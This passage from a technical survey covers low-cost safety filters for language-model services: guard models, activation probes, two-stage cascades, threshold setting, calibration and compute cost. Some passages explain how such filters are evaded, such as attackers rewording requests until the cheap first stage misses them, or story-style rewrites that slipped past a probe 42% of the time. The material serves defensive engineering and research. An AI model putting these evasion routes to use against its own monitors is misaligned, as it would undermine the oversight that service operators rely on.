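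Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy to show a benefit from reasoning, and expects it to help with policies that take several steps to apply, such as a rule that permits dosage questions from clinicians unless they concern controlled drugs or patients under twelve. Written reasoning also leaves a record that a person can check. A service doesn't have to generate that record for every request; it can ask for a rationale only when someone needs to audit a decision. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) builds this option into a guard that reasons in its hidden states and can reconstruct a written explanation afterwards.

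### HaloGuard's two sizes

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes two open-weight generative guards meant to work together. The 0.8-billion-parameter model runs on every request, where speed and memory matter most. The 4-billion-parameter model rechecks borderline cases, or replaces the smaller one where more delay is acceptable. Both read only the user's prompt, so checking answers requires another filter.

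Astroware generated most of the training prompts from a written policy with 2,940 subcategories of content. For each harmful subcategory, it also generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for a phishing email might be matched with a question about how staff can recognise one. These matched prompts stop a classifier from relying on alarming words. They also avoid a weakness of the content-safety test for Layer Enhanced Classification, where harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets.

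On seven English benchmarks, the small model averaged an F1 of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best rival guard. It is unclear whether the larger model mainly reduces misses or false alarms. In one table in *HaloGuard 1.0*, it has fewer misses than the small model (7.7% against 9.5%) and slightly more false alarms. In another, it has fewer false alarms (3.5% against 4.3%) and about the same misses. The difference matters for a second stage, whose main job is to clear the harmless requests that the first stage flagged.

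The small model also does badly in some languages, even though its training data covered 46. It flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English on the same test. At such rates a cascade saves little, because most harmless traffic still goes to the second stage. Using the larger model as that stage would not fix the problem, since it flagged 60.7% of the harmless Indic prompts. Both models would flag at least 29% of those prompts, however little their mistakes overlapped.

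Long inputs are also difficult for any small guard. Astroware trained its models on at most 1,200 tokens. For longer texts, it proposes scoring overlapping windows separately and flagging the whole input if any window looks unsafe. A 10,000-token input takes about four passes with windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048. This catches a harmful request buried in pages of filler, but it works less well when the parts of a request are far apart, because each window may look harmless by itself.

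### Re-using the protected model's computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways to build a filter from the protected model's hidden states. They used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and looked only at prompts, which make up most of the tokens a service processes.

The team trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Claude 3.5 models generated these from a written policy, and the team disguised many of them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. The harmful test set had about 4,000 dangerous questions, some disguised in ways not used in training, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a model. As baselines, the team trained four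 smaller models from the same family, which took about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the protected model.

They tried three kinds of linear probe:

- A mean probe averages the hidden states of all the tokens and scores the average.
- A moving-average probe scores every token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest value.
- A suffix probe adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and scores the hidden state of the last token.

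They also retrained a copy of the protected model's last layer. The lower layers run once, and their hidden states go to both the original last layer, which still produces the answer, and the copy, which completes a sentence with "harmful" or "not". This method uses nearly all of the large model, unlike truncation, which keeps the lower layers of a separate small one.

| Classifier | Illustrative cost, as a share of the protected model's | How well it detected harm |
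|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% baseline |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% baselines |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% baselines |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with the 25% baseline |

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve detection, measured as recall across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range in which a provider might run such a filter.

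On data like the training set, the retrained layer had a much higher error (loss) than fully trained models that did no better on the final test. A builder who judged the classifiers on that data would therefore have preferred the fully trained models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the large model underneath helps the retrained layer handle unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that tests on familiar data cannot measure. Comparisons of a re-use method with a small standalone model should therefore include disguises and sources absent from both training sets.

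The team then tried each classifier as the first stage of a cascade, with a full-sized classifier as the second. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage cut total compute more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. The moving-average probe was the best first stage for compute budgets under 5% of what the full-sized classifier uses.

The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. We can safely conclude that a linear probe uses far less compute than a separate model, but the 4.25% figure could be noticeably different in practice. The small baselines might also have done better with more training data or with distillation from a larger model.

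A more serious gap is that nobody had attacked these classifiers directly. The human testers' prompts came from attacks on other models with other defences. An attacker who can repeatedly try prompts against a probe may find it easier to fool than a separate model, partly because the probe sits inside the model under attack. The results show that re-use works against existing jailbreaks, but not how long it would keep working against people trying to beat it.

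### Finding a harmful passage in a long text

The mean probe did worse than the smallest baseline because a short harmful passage barely changes the average score of a long document. For example, if a 10,000-token document contains 20 harmful tokens, and a linear probe gives each of them a raw score of +4 and every other token −4, the average is −3.984. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts this to a probability of 0.018, which is the same, to three decimal places, as for a document with no harmful tokens.

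The moving-average probe uses the same weights but applies them to one token at a time:

$$s_t=\sigma(w^\top h_t+b),\qquad m_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1},\qquad m_0=0$$

Here $s_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $m_t$ is the running average. The text's final score is the highest $m_t$. Anthropic's team set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so each new token counts for half of the average and the weight of every older token halves. In the example, the average is 0.018 when the harmful passage begins. It rises to 0.50 after one harmful token, 0.74 after two and 0.95 after five. It falls again after the passage, but the final score is still the peak value.

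Smoothing also protects against false alarms caused by a single high-scoring token. If the average is near zero, one token can raise it only to about 0.5, which is below a threshold of 0.6. The probe can still raise false alarms on long texts, because a few neighbouring tokens are more likely to score high by accident somewhere in them. A builder who sets the threshold on short prompts should check it on long harmless ones.

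Google DeepMind met the same problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so the team looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long texts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* proposes replacing the weighted average with a maximum:

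$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\; v_h^\top y_j$$

Each $y_j$ is a token's hidden state after a small neural network has processed it, and each of the $H$ learned vectors $v_h$ detects a different sign of misuse. The probe finds the strongest match for each sign anywhere in the text and adds up these matches, so harmless filler cannot dilute the result. Another version averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Like the moving average, this makes the score less dependent on any one token.

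### Probes that read more or compute more

A linear probe on one layer needs the least compute, and several other designs need a little more. Meyoyan and Del Corro built a probe that uses every layer and every token. It first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layers' vectors into a single one for a linear classifier. They tried simple pooling, a small learned gate with about 100,000 parameters, and a larger attention mechanism with 35 million, all on a frozen Llama 3.2 3B.

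| Probe or guard | WildGuardMix, F1 | ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix, F1 | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 82.8 | 53.3 | 30 ms |
| Learned gate | 86.0 | 64.8 | 31 ms |
| Attention | 88.6 | 72.9 | 40 ms |
| WildGuard, a separate 7B guard | 88.9 | 70.8 | 100 ms |

The times include the protected model, which on its own took 26 milliseconds to read the prompt and write one token. The attention probe nearly equalled the separate guard on familiar data and slightly beat it on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The probe would have scored 84.5 instead of 72.9 on ToxicChat if it had been trained on that dataset, so it lost more than ten points on new kinds of traffic. The speed comparison favors the probes because the protected model was smaller than the guard and had to wait for the guard to finish. A small guard would add proportionally much less time to a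 frontier model, and the two could run at the same time.

The learned gate has a weakness on long inputs, which these tests would not have shown. It gives each token a score between −1 and 1 and converts the scores into weights with a softmax, so one token can weigh at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as much as another. In the 10,000-token document above, the 20 harmful tokens could receive at most 1.5% of the total weight. The moving average and the maximum have no such limit.

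Reading more than the last token may not always be necessary. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* reports that the last token's final hidden state was enough to robustly detect unsafe prompts. A provider can first test a probe that reads only this state, and keep the larger probe only if it catches more unsafe prompts.

Truncated polynomial classifiers keep the single vector but compute more from it. Here "truncated" refers to a formula that can stop early, not to a model with missing layers. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start from an ordinary linear probe on the average hidden state $z$ and add terms of higher degree:

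$$P_n(z)=b+w^\top z+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r^{[k]}\left(u_r^{[k]\top}z\right)^k$$

The $u$ vectors and the $\lambda$ numbers are learned, and $R$ was 64. The second-degree term lets the classifier respond to pairs of numbers in the hidden state, such as two that signal harm only when both are high. The third-degree term does the same for groups of three. Oldfield and colleagues train one term at a time and freeze the earlier ones, so the formula gives a usable score even if evaluation stops after any term.

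An operator can fix the number of terms in advance or let it vary by prompt. With a cut-off of 0.1, the classifier stops as soon as the probability of harm is below 0.1 or above 0.9. It would stop after the linear part for a prompt that scores 0.97 there, but compute the next term for one that scores 0.6. On Gemma 3 27B, this gave about the same accuracy as computing all five degrees for every prompt, and used little more compute than the linear probe.

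The gains over a linear probe were small on WildGuardMix, where F1 rose by 0.8 points on Gemma, 1.4 on gpt-oss-20b, 1.2 on Llama 3.2 3B and almost nothing on Qwen3 30B. They were larger on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, the polynomial probe for Gemma wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5% for the linear probe, and caught slightly more harmful ones. Stopping early saves little computation, since even the full formula has only about 0.005% as many parameters as the protected model, so a provider may as well compute every term if tests show that the extra terms help. Because the method starts from an average over all tokens, it needs a change like the moving average before it can handle long inputs. Oldfield and colleagues did not test it with small training sets, where the extra terms could overfit.

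*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks answers as they stream, using a small neural network attached to the protected model's last layer to score every token. The network took 0.4 milliseconds per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model took 48 milliseconds to generate one. Training the network is difficult because datasets label whole answers, and most words in a harmful answer are harmless. *ShieldHead* starts by giving each token its answer's label, then gradually adjusts the labels according to whether the token's hidden state is more like typical safe or typical unsafe ones.

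### Choosing a first stage

The choice depends mostly on whether the deployer has access to the main model's activations. Providers and companies that host an open-weight model themselves do, and they should try a probe before adding another model. For a customer of a closed API, the number of labelled examples matters most. A few dozen can be enough to train a linear classifier on a truncated model if the policy is narrow, while LeanGuard's results were obtained with tens of thousands.

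HaloGuard's false alarms show that builders should test whichever method they choose in each language they serve. They should also give little weight to small differences in benchmark scores. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent mistakes and attributed 51% to wrong benchmark labels. It applied its own policy, so the true share may be lower, but even half that share could reverse the ranking of two guards whose scores are one point apart.

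The table gives a starting point for each situation. If two rows fit, the builder can run both filters on the same sample of real traffic.

| Who runs the filter | Access to activations | Labelled examples | Languages | Time allowed | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, checking prompts | Yes | Tens of thousands, possibly synthetic | Those in the training data | Almost none | Linear probe with a moving average or maximum over tokens |
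| Provider, checking prompts | Yes | Tens of thousands, possibly synthetic | Those in the training data | A short extra step before the answer | Retrained copy of the last layer |
| Provider, checking answers as they stream | Yes | Tens of thousands | Those in the training data | Under a millisecond per token | Small classifier that scores every token |
| Customer | No | None | Those the chosen model handles well | Enough to write a short rationale | Small general model with a written policy, asked to reason first |
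| Customer | No | Dozens to a few thousand | Those in the examples that the open model also handles well | One pass through part of a small model | Truncated model with a linear classifier |
| Customer | No | About 30,000 or more | Mainly English | One pass through a very small model | Encoder trained on labels alone |
| Customer | No | Enough for testing only | Several | One pass through a small model, plus a short verdict | Ready-made multilingual guard, tested in each language |

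## Setting thresholds and deciding what goes to a second check

Any first stage gives each request a score, and the builder must decide which scores send a request to the second stage. The suspicion rule escalates every request that scores above a threshold and allows the rest. The uncertainty rule escalates only requests with scores in the middle, and accepts the first stage's verdict when the score is very low or very high.

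### Suspicious requests or uncertain ones

Under the suspicion rule, the first stage can pass a request but can't block one, so the system refuses a request only if both stages flag it. This removes most false alarms, but a harmful request gets through if either stage misses it. Cunningham and colleagues used this rule in the cascades described in the previous section.

Under the uncertainty rule, the first stage can wrongly block or wrongly allow a prompt without a second check. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule in a pipeline called GuardChain. A list of text patterns decides some prompts. A classifier based on word frequencies then scores the rest, blocking those above 0.65, allowing those below 0.35, and sending the others to a neural network with 130 million parameters.

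Both rules are special cases of a three-way rule with two thresholds, $t_1$ and $t_2$, applied to the score $s$:

$$\text{decision}(s)=\begin{cases}\text{pass} & s\le t_1\\ \text{escalate} & t_1<s<t_2\\ \text{block} & s\ge t_2\end{cases}$$

If no score can reach $t_2$, the result is the suspicion rule. GuardChain sets the two thresholds at equal distances from 0.5. Google DeepMind started with a similar band for its cyberattack probes, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls it suboptimal and sets the two thresholds separately, because a wrong pass and a wrong block do different amounts of damage.

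Blocking requests outright at the first stage usually saves little second-stage computation, because harmful requests are rare. The main benefit of blocking is that it can stop harmful requests the second stage would have missed.

### What the first stage passes is never seen again

Let $r_1$ be the share of harmful requests that the first stage escalates under the suspicion rule, and $r_2$ the share of those that the second stage then blocks. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the same shares for harmless requests. A request has to go through both steps before the cascade blocks it, so the cascade's recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ are products:

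$$R=r_1\,r_2,\qquad F=f_1\,f_2$$

Since $r_2$ cannot exceed 1, $R$ cannot exceed $r_1$, so even a perfect second stage cannot catch anything the first stage doesn't send it.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage escalates 95% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The second stage blocks 90% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

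| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Sent to the second stage | 95 | 49,995 |
| Blocked | about 86 | about 500 |
| Passed to the protected model | about 14 | about 999,400 |

A perfect second stage would raise the number of harmful requests stopped from 86 to 95. The first stage never escalates the other five, so catching them requires lowering its threshold. If it then escalated 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, the cascade would stop 89 with the original second stage, but second-stage work would double and false blocks could as much as double.

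The gain over a single filter is large. If the first stage did the blocking alone, it would refuse about 50,000 harmless requests instead of 500. Yet 500 of the cascade's 585 or so blocks, about 85%, are still mistakes, even though it blocks only one harmless request in 2,000. Precision depends on the base rate, the share $\pi$ of all requests that are harmful:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

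When $\pi$ is one in 10,000, the cascade's precision is 15%. If one request in 100 were harmful, its precision would be 94%. For half of its blocks to be correct at the lower base rate, the cascade could block only about one harmless request in 11,700. A service that can't reach that rate should keep the consequences of a block mild, for example by using a fallback model, and should not treat a single block as proof of bad intent.

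To do this calculation for a real system, a builder has to measure $r_2$ and $f_2$ on escalated requests. The harmless requests that get escalated are the ones that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses, so a guard that flags 1% of ordinary traffic may flag far more than 1% of these. In the worst case, the first stage escalates every harmless request that the second stage would flag. A second stage that flags 1% of all harmless traffic would then block about 10,000 harmless requests in the example instead of 500.

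Suppose the first stage blocks its highest-scoring requests outright, and these include 40 of the 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. If the second stage performs as before on the rest, the cascade stops about 90 harmful requests instead of 86 and blocks about 600 harmless ones instead of 500. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the second stage would have caught most of these obvious cases anyway.

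### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

The simplest way to choose the first threshold is to start from the share of harmless requests that the second stage has the capacity to check. For a share of 5%, the builder scores 20,000 ordinary requests and sets the threshold at the score that 1,000 of them exceed. The sample needs no labels, because at a base rate of one in 10,000 it contains only about two harmful requests. The sampling error in the resulting false positive rate is about 0.3 percentage points either way. The builder then measures recall at that threshold on a separate set of harmful requests.

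This shortcut fails for the final block, where the target might be 0.05%. At that rate, the same 20,000 requests would contain about ten false blocks, and chance could move that number anywhere from 4 to 16. The harmful requests also matter here, because one or two among a dozen blocks noticeably change the estimate. The builder needs a much larger sample, and someone has to read the blocked requests.

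It is tempting to skip all this and use the filter's own confidence, for example by blocking whatever it rates at least 90% likely to be harmful. That works only if the filter is calibrated, meaning that among the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

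$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$. If a bin's average confidence is 95% but only 80% of its verdicts are right, its gap is 15 points.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured expected calibration error (ECE) for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for answers, from MD-Judge. Llama Guard and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence. Accurate guards can still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

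Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a guard's scores, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. Liu and colleagues found it more useful for judging answers, but had better results on prompts with contextual calibration, which corrects for the verdict a guard leans towards when its input is empty. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of a yes-or-no guard's scores, so a builder who sets the threshold by how many ordinary requests it flags would flag the same requests with or without it. Calibration matters when a rule treats the score as a probability, as GuardChain's band around 0.5 does.

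Even a perfectly calibrated filter stops being calibrated when the base rate changes. The odds of harm shift in proportion to the odds in the traffic:

$$\frac{p_{\text{live}}}{1-p_{\text{live}}}=\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-p_{\text{test}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{live}}/(1-\pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a score of 0.9 means the odds are nine to one that a request is harmful. In traffic where only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means a chance of about 9 in 10,000.

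GuardChain shows that the uncertainty rule can fail badly when the first stage is confident but wrong. Majhi and colleagues tested the system on 3,196 attacks from five collections held out of the first stage's training data. The pattern list and word-frequency classifier labelled 2,307 of these attacks (72%) harmless, and adding the neural network caught only 397 of them. The paper says all 2,307 were misjudged too confidently to be escalated, but the 397 catches imply that the number was nearer 1,900. Either way, well over half the attacks never reached a second check. The classifier had learned which words marked the attacks in its training set, so it labelled attacks that used different words harmless.

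Widening the margin around 0.5 from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on these attacks from 0.478 to 0.573, which corresponds to a rise in recall from about 32% to 40%. The neural network by itself had a recall of 97.5%, but it also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test. On familiar attacks, the wider margin barely changed F1, so a builder who tuned it on those would have seen no reason to accept the extra escalations.

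A builder can also choose thresholds by putting a price on each error. Google DeepMind's team weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. On its validation data, it picked the threshold that minimised

$$\frac{10F+(1-R)}{11}$$

These weights favor users' convenience over safety less than they appear to, because they apply to rates and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. In the million-request example, one extra missed attack raises the miss rate by a full percentage point, while 1,000 extra false alarms raise the false positive rate by only a tenth of a point. At that base rate, the formula treats one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Anyone who borrows such weights would need to redo this conversion for their own traffic.

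### How much traffic to escalate

As a cascade escalates more requests, its accuracy and compute use move closer to those of its second stage. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) measured this with a 147-million-parameter encoder as the first stage and YuFeng-XGuard, an 8-billion-parameter generative guard, as the second. The encoder labels harmful content and finds personal data in one pass. The cascade escalated any item on which the encoder's confidence fell below a set level. The test used a multilingual benchmark called PolyGuard, which is different from the policy-based PolyGuard in earlier sections.

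| Confidence needed to skip the second stage | Prompts escalated | F1 on prompts | Answers escalated | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (encoder alone) | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| All items go to the 8B guard | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

The first escalations are the most valuable. Escalating the first 43% of prompts raised F1 by 11.2 points, about a quarter of a point for each percent of traffic. Escalating the last 38% raised it by 4.7 points, about half as much per percent. At the 0.99 setting, the large guard still checks nearly two thirds of the prompts, so most of the saving is gone, and the cascade still trails the large guard by almost five points. That gap comes from prompts on which the encoder was at least 99% confident, which suggests that it was wrong more often than its confidence implied.

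Real traffic should be easier for such a cascade than benchmarks, which contain far more harmful and borderline items than most services receive. The encoder alone scores 30 points below the large guard on answers, which is a more lasting problem. A service that mainly checks answers would therefore do better to find a stronger first stage than to escalate more items.

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, sets the escalation threshold $\theta$ under explicit limits on delay and false positives. The task is to screen Chinese-language prompts about law and compliance, where an honest question about a criminal statute can contain the same words as a violation. A word-frequency classifier on an ordinary processor (CPU) makes the first decision. If its confidence is below $\theta$, a 322-million-parameter encoder on a specialised AI chip makes the final one. Chen's method chooses $\theta$ on validation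 data to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Pr(\text{error})+\gamma\,\Pr(\text{false positive})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{delay}]\le T_{\max}$$

With $\gamma$ above 1, a false block costs more than twice as much as a miss. A sweep over 635 prompts, 238 of them harmless, shows the effect of $\theta$:

| $\theta$ | Escalated | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 97.2% | 6 of 238 |
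| 0.70 | 8.3% | 97.3% | 6 of 238 |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 98.6% | 0 of 238 |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 98.6% | 0 of 238 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 98.9% | 1 of 238 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes between 0.70 and 0.80, yet the live system used 0.70. In a live test on 130 prompts, it escalated seven, classified 129 correctly and flagged none of the 48 harmless ones. This is only weak evidence that it flags fewer harmless prompts than the 2.5% found in the sweep, because a filter with that rate would flag none of 48 about 30% of the time.

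The live cascade was also slower than its second stage alone, averaging 41.6 milliseconds compared with 21.8 when every prompt went straight to the encoder. Both are within the 50 milliseconds that Chen gives as a typical limit. The word-frequency classifier needed 38.9 milliseconds of CPU time, much of it spent comparing each prompt with stored examples. With these timings, the cascade makes sense only if the AI chip is too busy or too expensive to handle all the traffic.

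Chen calls the cascade calibrated, but the word-frequency classifier, whose confidence determines escalation, has an ECE of 13.1%, compared with 1.1% for the encoder. The threshold can still work because Chen's method sets it using measured errors, without assuming that a confidence of 0.70 means 70% accuracy. The threshold would need to be reset whenever the traffic changed.

### Training a router

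The rules so far use only the first stage's score for a request. High uncertainty shows that the first stage may be wrong, but escalating wastes computation if the second stage would be wrong too. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a small router network to pick out the requests that a small guard gets wrong and a large one gets right. One example in its data is an exchange about the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 classified it as harmful, and the 8-billion-parameter version correctly classified it as safe.

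Lee and colleagues built the router's training set by running both guards on labelled examples and marking each case where only the large guard was right. Such cases are scarce, so they had a language model write seven paraphrases of every example. The router reads the last token's hidden state at the small guard's final layer. The small guard has already computed this state, so the router adds very little computation.

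The possible gain from routing is large. On WildGuardMix, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. An ideal router with access to the right answers would reach 0.81 while sending only 5% of items to the large guard. It would beat both guards because it would keep the small guard's verdict wherever only the large guard is wrong.

The trained router falls well short of that ideal. Its F1 for choosing which items to escalate averaged 0.50 over six benchmarks, compared with 0.35 for a rule that escalates when the small guard's probability of harm is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The router scored higher on five of the six. The routed system's overall safety F1 was close to the large guard's, and it added less delay than the uncertainty rules did.

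Calibrating the small guard first made the uncertainty rule worse, with routing scores from 0.17 to 0.29. Calibration probably moved many overconfident scores towards the middle and into the band, so the rule sent on many requests that didn't need a second check. Retuning the band after calibration might have helped, but it wouldn't fix the deeper problem that the small guard's score carries no information about the large guard's mistakes.

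A router can also escalate a request that the small guard confidently rates as safe if its hidden state resembles those of past mistakes, which neither threshold rule can do. This benefit depends on the training data, and a new kind of attack may not resemble any past mistake. Lee and colleagues also prove that the routed system's expected loss exceeds the ideal router's by at most a constant times the square root of the misrouting rate. Removing three quarters of the routing errors therefore only halves the bound.

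The router's only information about the large guard comes from the training labels. When Lee and colleagues also gave it the large guard's hidden states as input, it became more accurate, but the system ran slower than the large guard alone.

### When a cascade beats its own second stage

Cunningham and colleagues found that their cascades, in which a weaker classifier decides which requests go to a stronger one, often did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. They attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a first stage with a low threshold remove many harmless requests that the second would have flagged by mistake, but few harmful ones that the second would have caught.

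The million-request example illustrates this if we assume that the second stage performs equally well on all traffic. Used alone, the second stage would stop 90 harmful requests and block about 10,000 harmless ones. The cascade stops four or five fewer harmful requests and blocks 9,500 fewer harmless ones. To match that false positive rate alone, the second stage would need a much higher threshold and could easily miss more than five additional harmful requests. If both stages made the same mistakes, the cascade would lose this advantage.

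Google DeepMind's team saw a similar effect. Sending about 8% of requests from its probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model prompted to act as a classifier, gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Sending many more raised the error again. The evidence for a real improvement is modest because the error bars overlap and the team chose the best share using the test results.

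Combining filters that make different errors does not always improve results. In GuardChain's tests on familiar attacks, only 23% of the errors of a word-frequency classifier and the neural network overlapped, but the full pipeline had an F1 of 0.911, below both the word-frequency classifier it used (0.968) and the neural network (0.960). Most of the drop seems to come from the pattern list at the front, because adding the list to the word-frequency classifier alone lowered F1 to 0.909. Only 1.9% of prompts reached the neural network, too few for it to correct the earlier mistakes.

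An attacker can undo the benefit of even a well-built cascade. On a fixed test set, the first stage misses a small, roughly random share of the harmful requests, but an attacker who can keep rewording a request will search for those misses. If the first stage is easier to fool than the second, the attacker only has to make a request look harmless to the first, because the second will then never receive it. Cunningham and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that their improvement would survive a direct attack.

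In DeepMind's results, the gap between the two stages depended on the type of request. On plain cyberattack requests, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6%. When another model had rewritten the requests as parts of a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. On publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash 8.7%, so testing only on those would have made the probe look safer. The rewriting model made one attempt at each request and had no feedback from the probe, so a persistent attacker could probably do better. Under the suspicion rule, if the probe misses 42% of the story requests, the cascade's recall on them can't exceed 58%, however good the second stage is.

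## Counting the cost and the delay

If a cascade's first stage costs $c_1$ per request, its second stage costs $c_2$, and its escalation rate is $e$, the average cost of screening a request is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues use this formula in their work on reusing the protected model's computation. They measure $e$ only on harmless requests because harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. The formula applies to computation and money, and also to average delay when the stages run one after the other.

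### Operations per token

A language model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A 4-billion-parameter guard therefore performs about 8 billion operations per token. This rule of thumb leaves out the part of the attention step that grows with the length of the text.

Cunningham and colleagues compare that guard with a linear probe that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They calculate with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per token vector, so the probe needs $2\times46\times4{,}096$, or about 377,000, operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the guard. The released model has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, which raises the probe's count to about 667,000 but barely changes the comparison.

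A truncated model falls between the two. Looking up a vector in the token table takes almost no computation, so only the layers kept after truncation need to be counted.

| Classifier | Operations per token | Share of a 27B protected model's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe reading every layer | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, cut after 12 of its 24 layers | about 0.35 billion | 0.6% |
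| 4B guard | about 8 billion | 15% |

Operation counts don't always predict speed. *PGuard* (2026) describes a small classifier built into the protected model that slowed the service down, mainly while the model was processing the prompt. A model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but a simple implementation of a moving average updates one token at a time, so the hardware has to launch a long series of tiny steps. *PGuard* rewrites the average so that the software can compute it for a whole block of tokens at once. A provider adding a moving-average probe should therefore time it on long prompts.

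The cost of running a separate guard depends heavily on how many answers it checks at once. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that checks answers as they stream. On one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre accelerator, it took 22.2 milliseconds to score the next token of a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers together. Checking one answer at a time therefore uses about 60 times as much H100 time per token as checking 64 together.

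### Why the first stage has to be very cheap

In one cascade that Anthropic tested, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433 units on average. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, as Cunningham and colleagues reported.

This cascade costs 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. Escalating fewer requests would save little, because the first stage alone costs 33%.

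| First stage's cost, relative to the second's | Escalation rate | Cascade's cost, relative to the second stage alone | First stage's share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 43% | 77% |
| 1/3 | 5% | 38% | 87% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 10% | 11% | 9% |

The two stages add equal compute when the first stage's compute per request, as a fraction of the second stage's, equals the escalation rate. If the first stage uses more than that, the builder should look for a lighter one before trying to escalate less. Anthropic's later system used a probe, which needs almost no compute, and escalated 5.5% of traffic. By the formula, this should cut compute by a factor of 0.433/0.055, or about eight, and Anthropic reported roughly that reduction.

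### A customer's budget

A customer of a closed API has to pay for a separate filter. Suppose the customer sends a million requests a month, each 1,250 tokens long. Wizwand's *Guardrail evaluation on Representative guardrail task ~1250 tokens* lists prices for checks of about that length from *Luna-2* (2026), a paper from the guardrail vendor Galileo. A thousand checks cost \$8.20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and \$5.85 with Gemini 3 Pro, so checking every request once would cost \$8,200 or \$5,850 a month. These are February 2026 figures for models no longer at the frontier, so a current estimate would need today's price for the model the customer would use.

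The alternative is to run the truncated Qwen model on a rented accelerator, at an assumed \$3 an hour. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports testing a guard with a few billion active parameters at up to 50 requests a second. The truncated model needs far less computation per token. At the same request rate, it would perform about 22 trillion operations a second, which is well within the capacity of one data-centre accelerator, so this budget assumes 50 requests a second.

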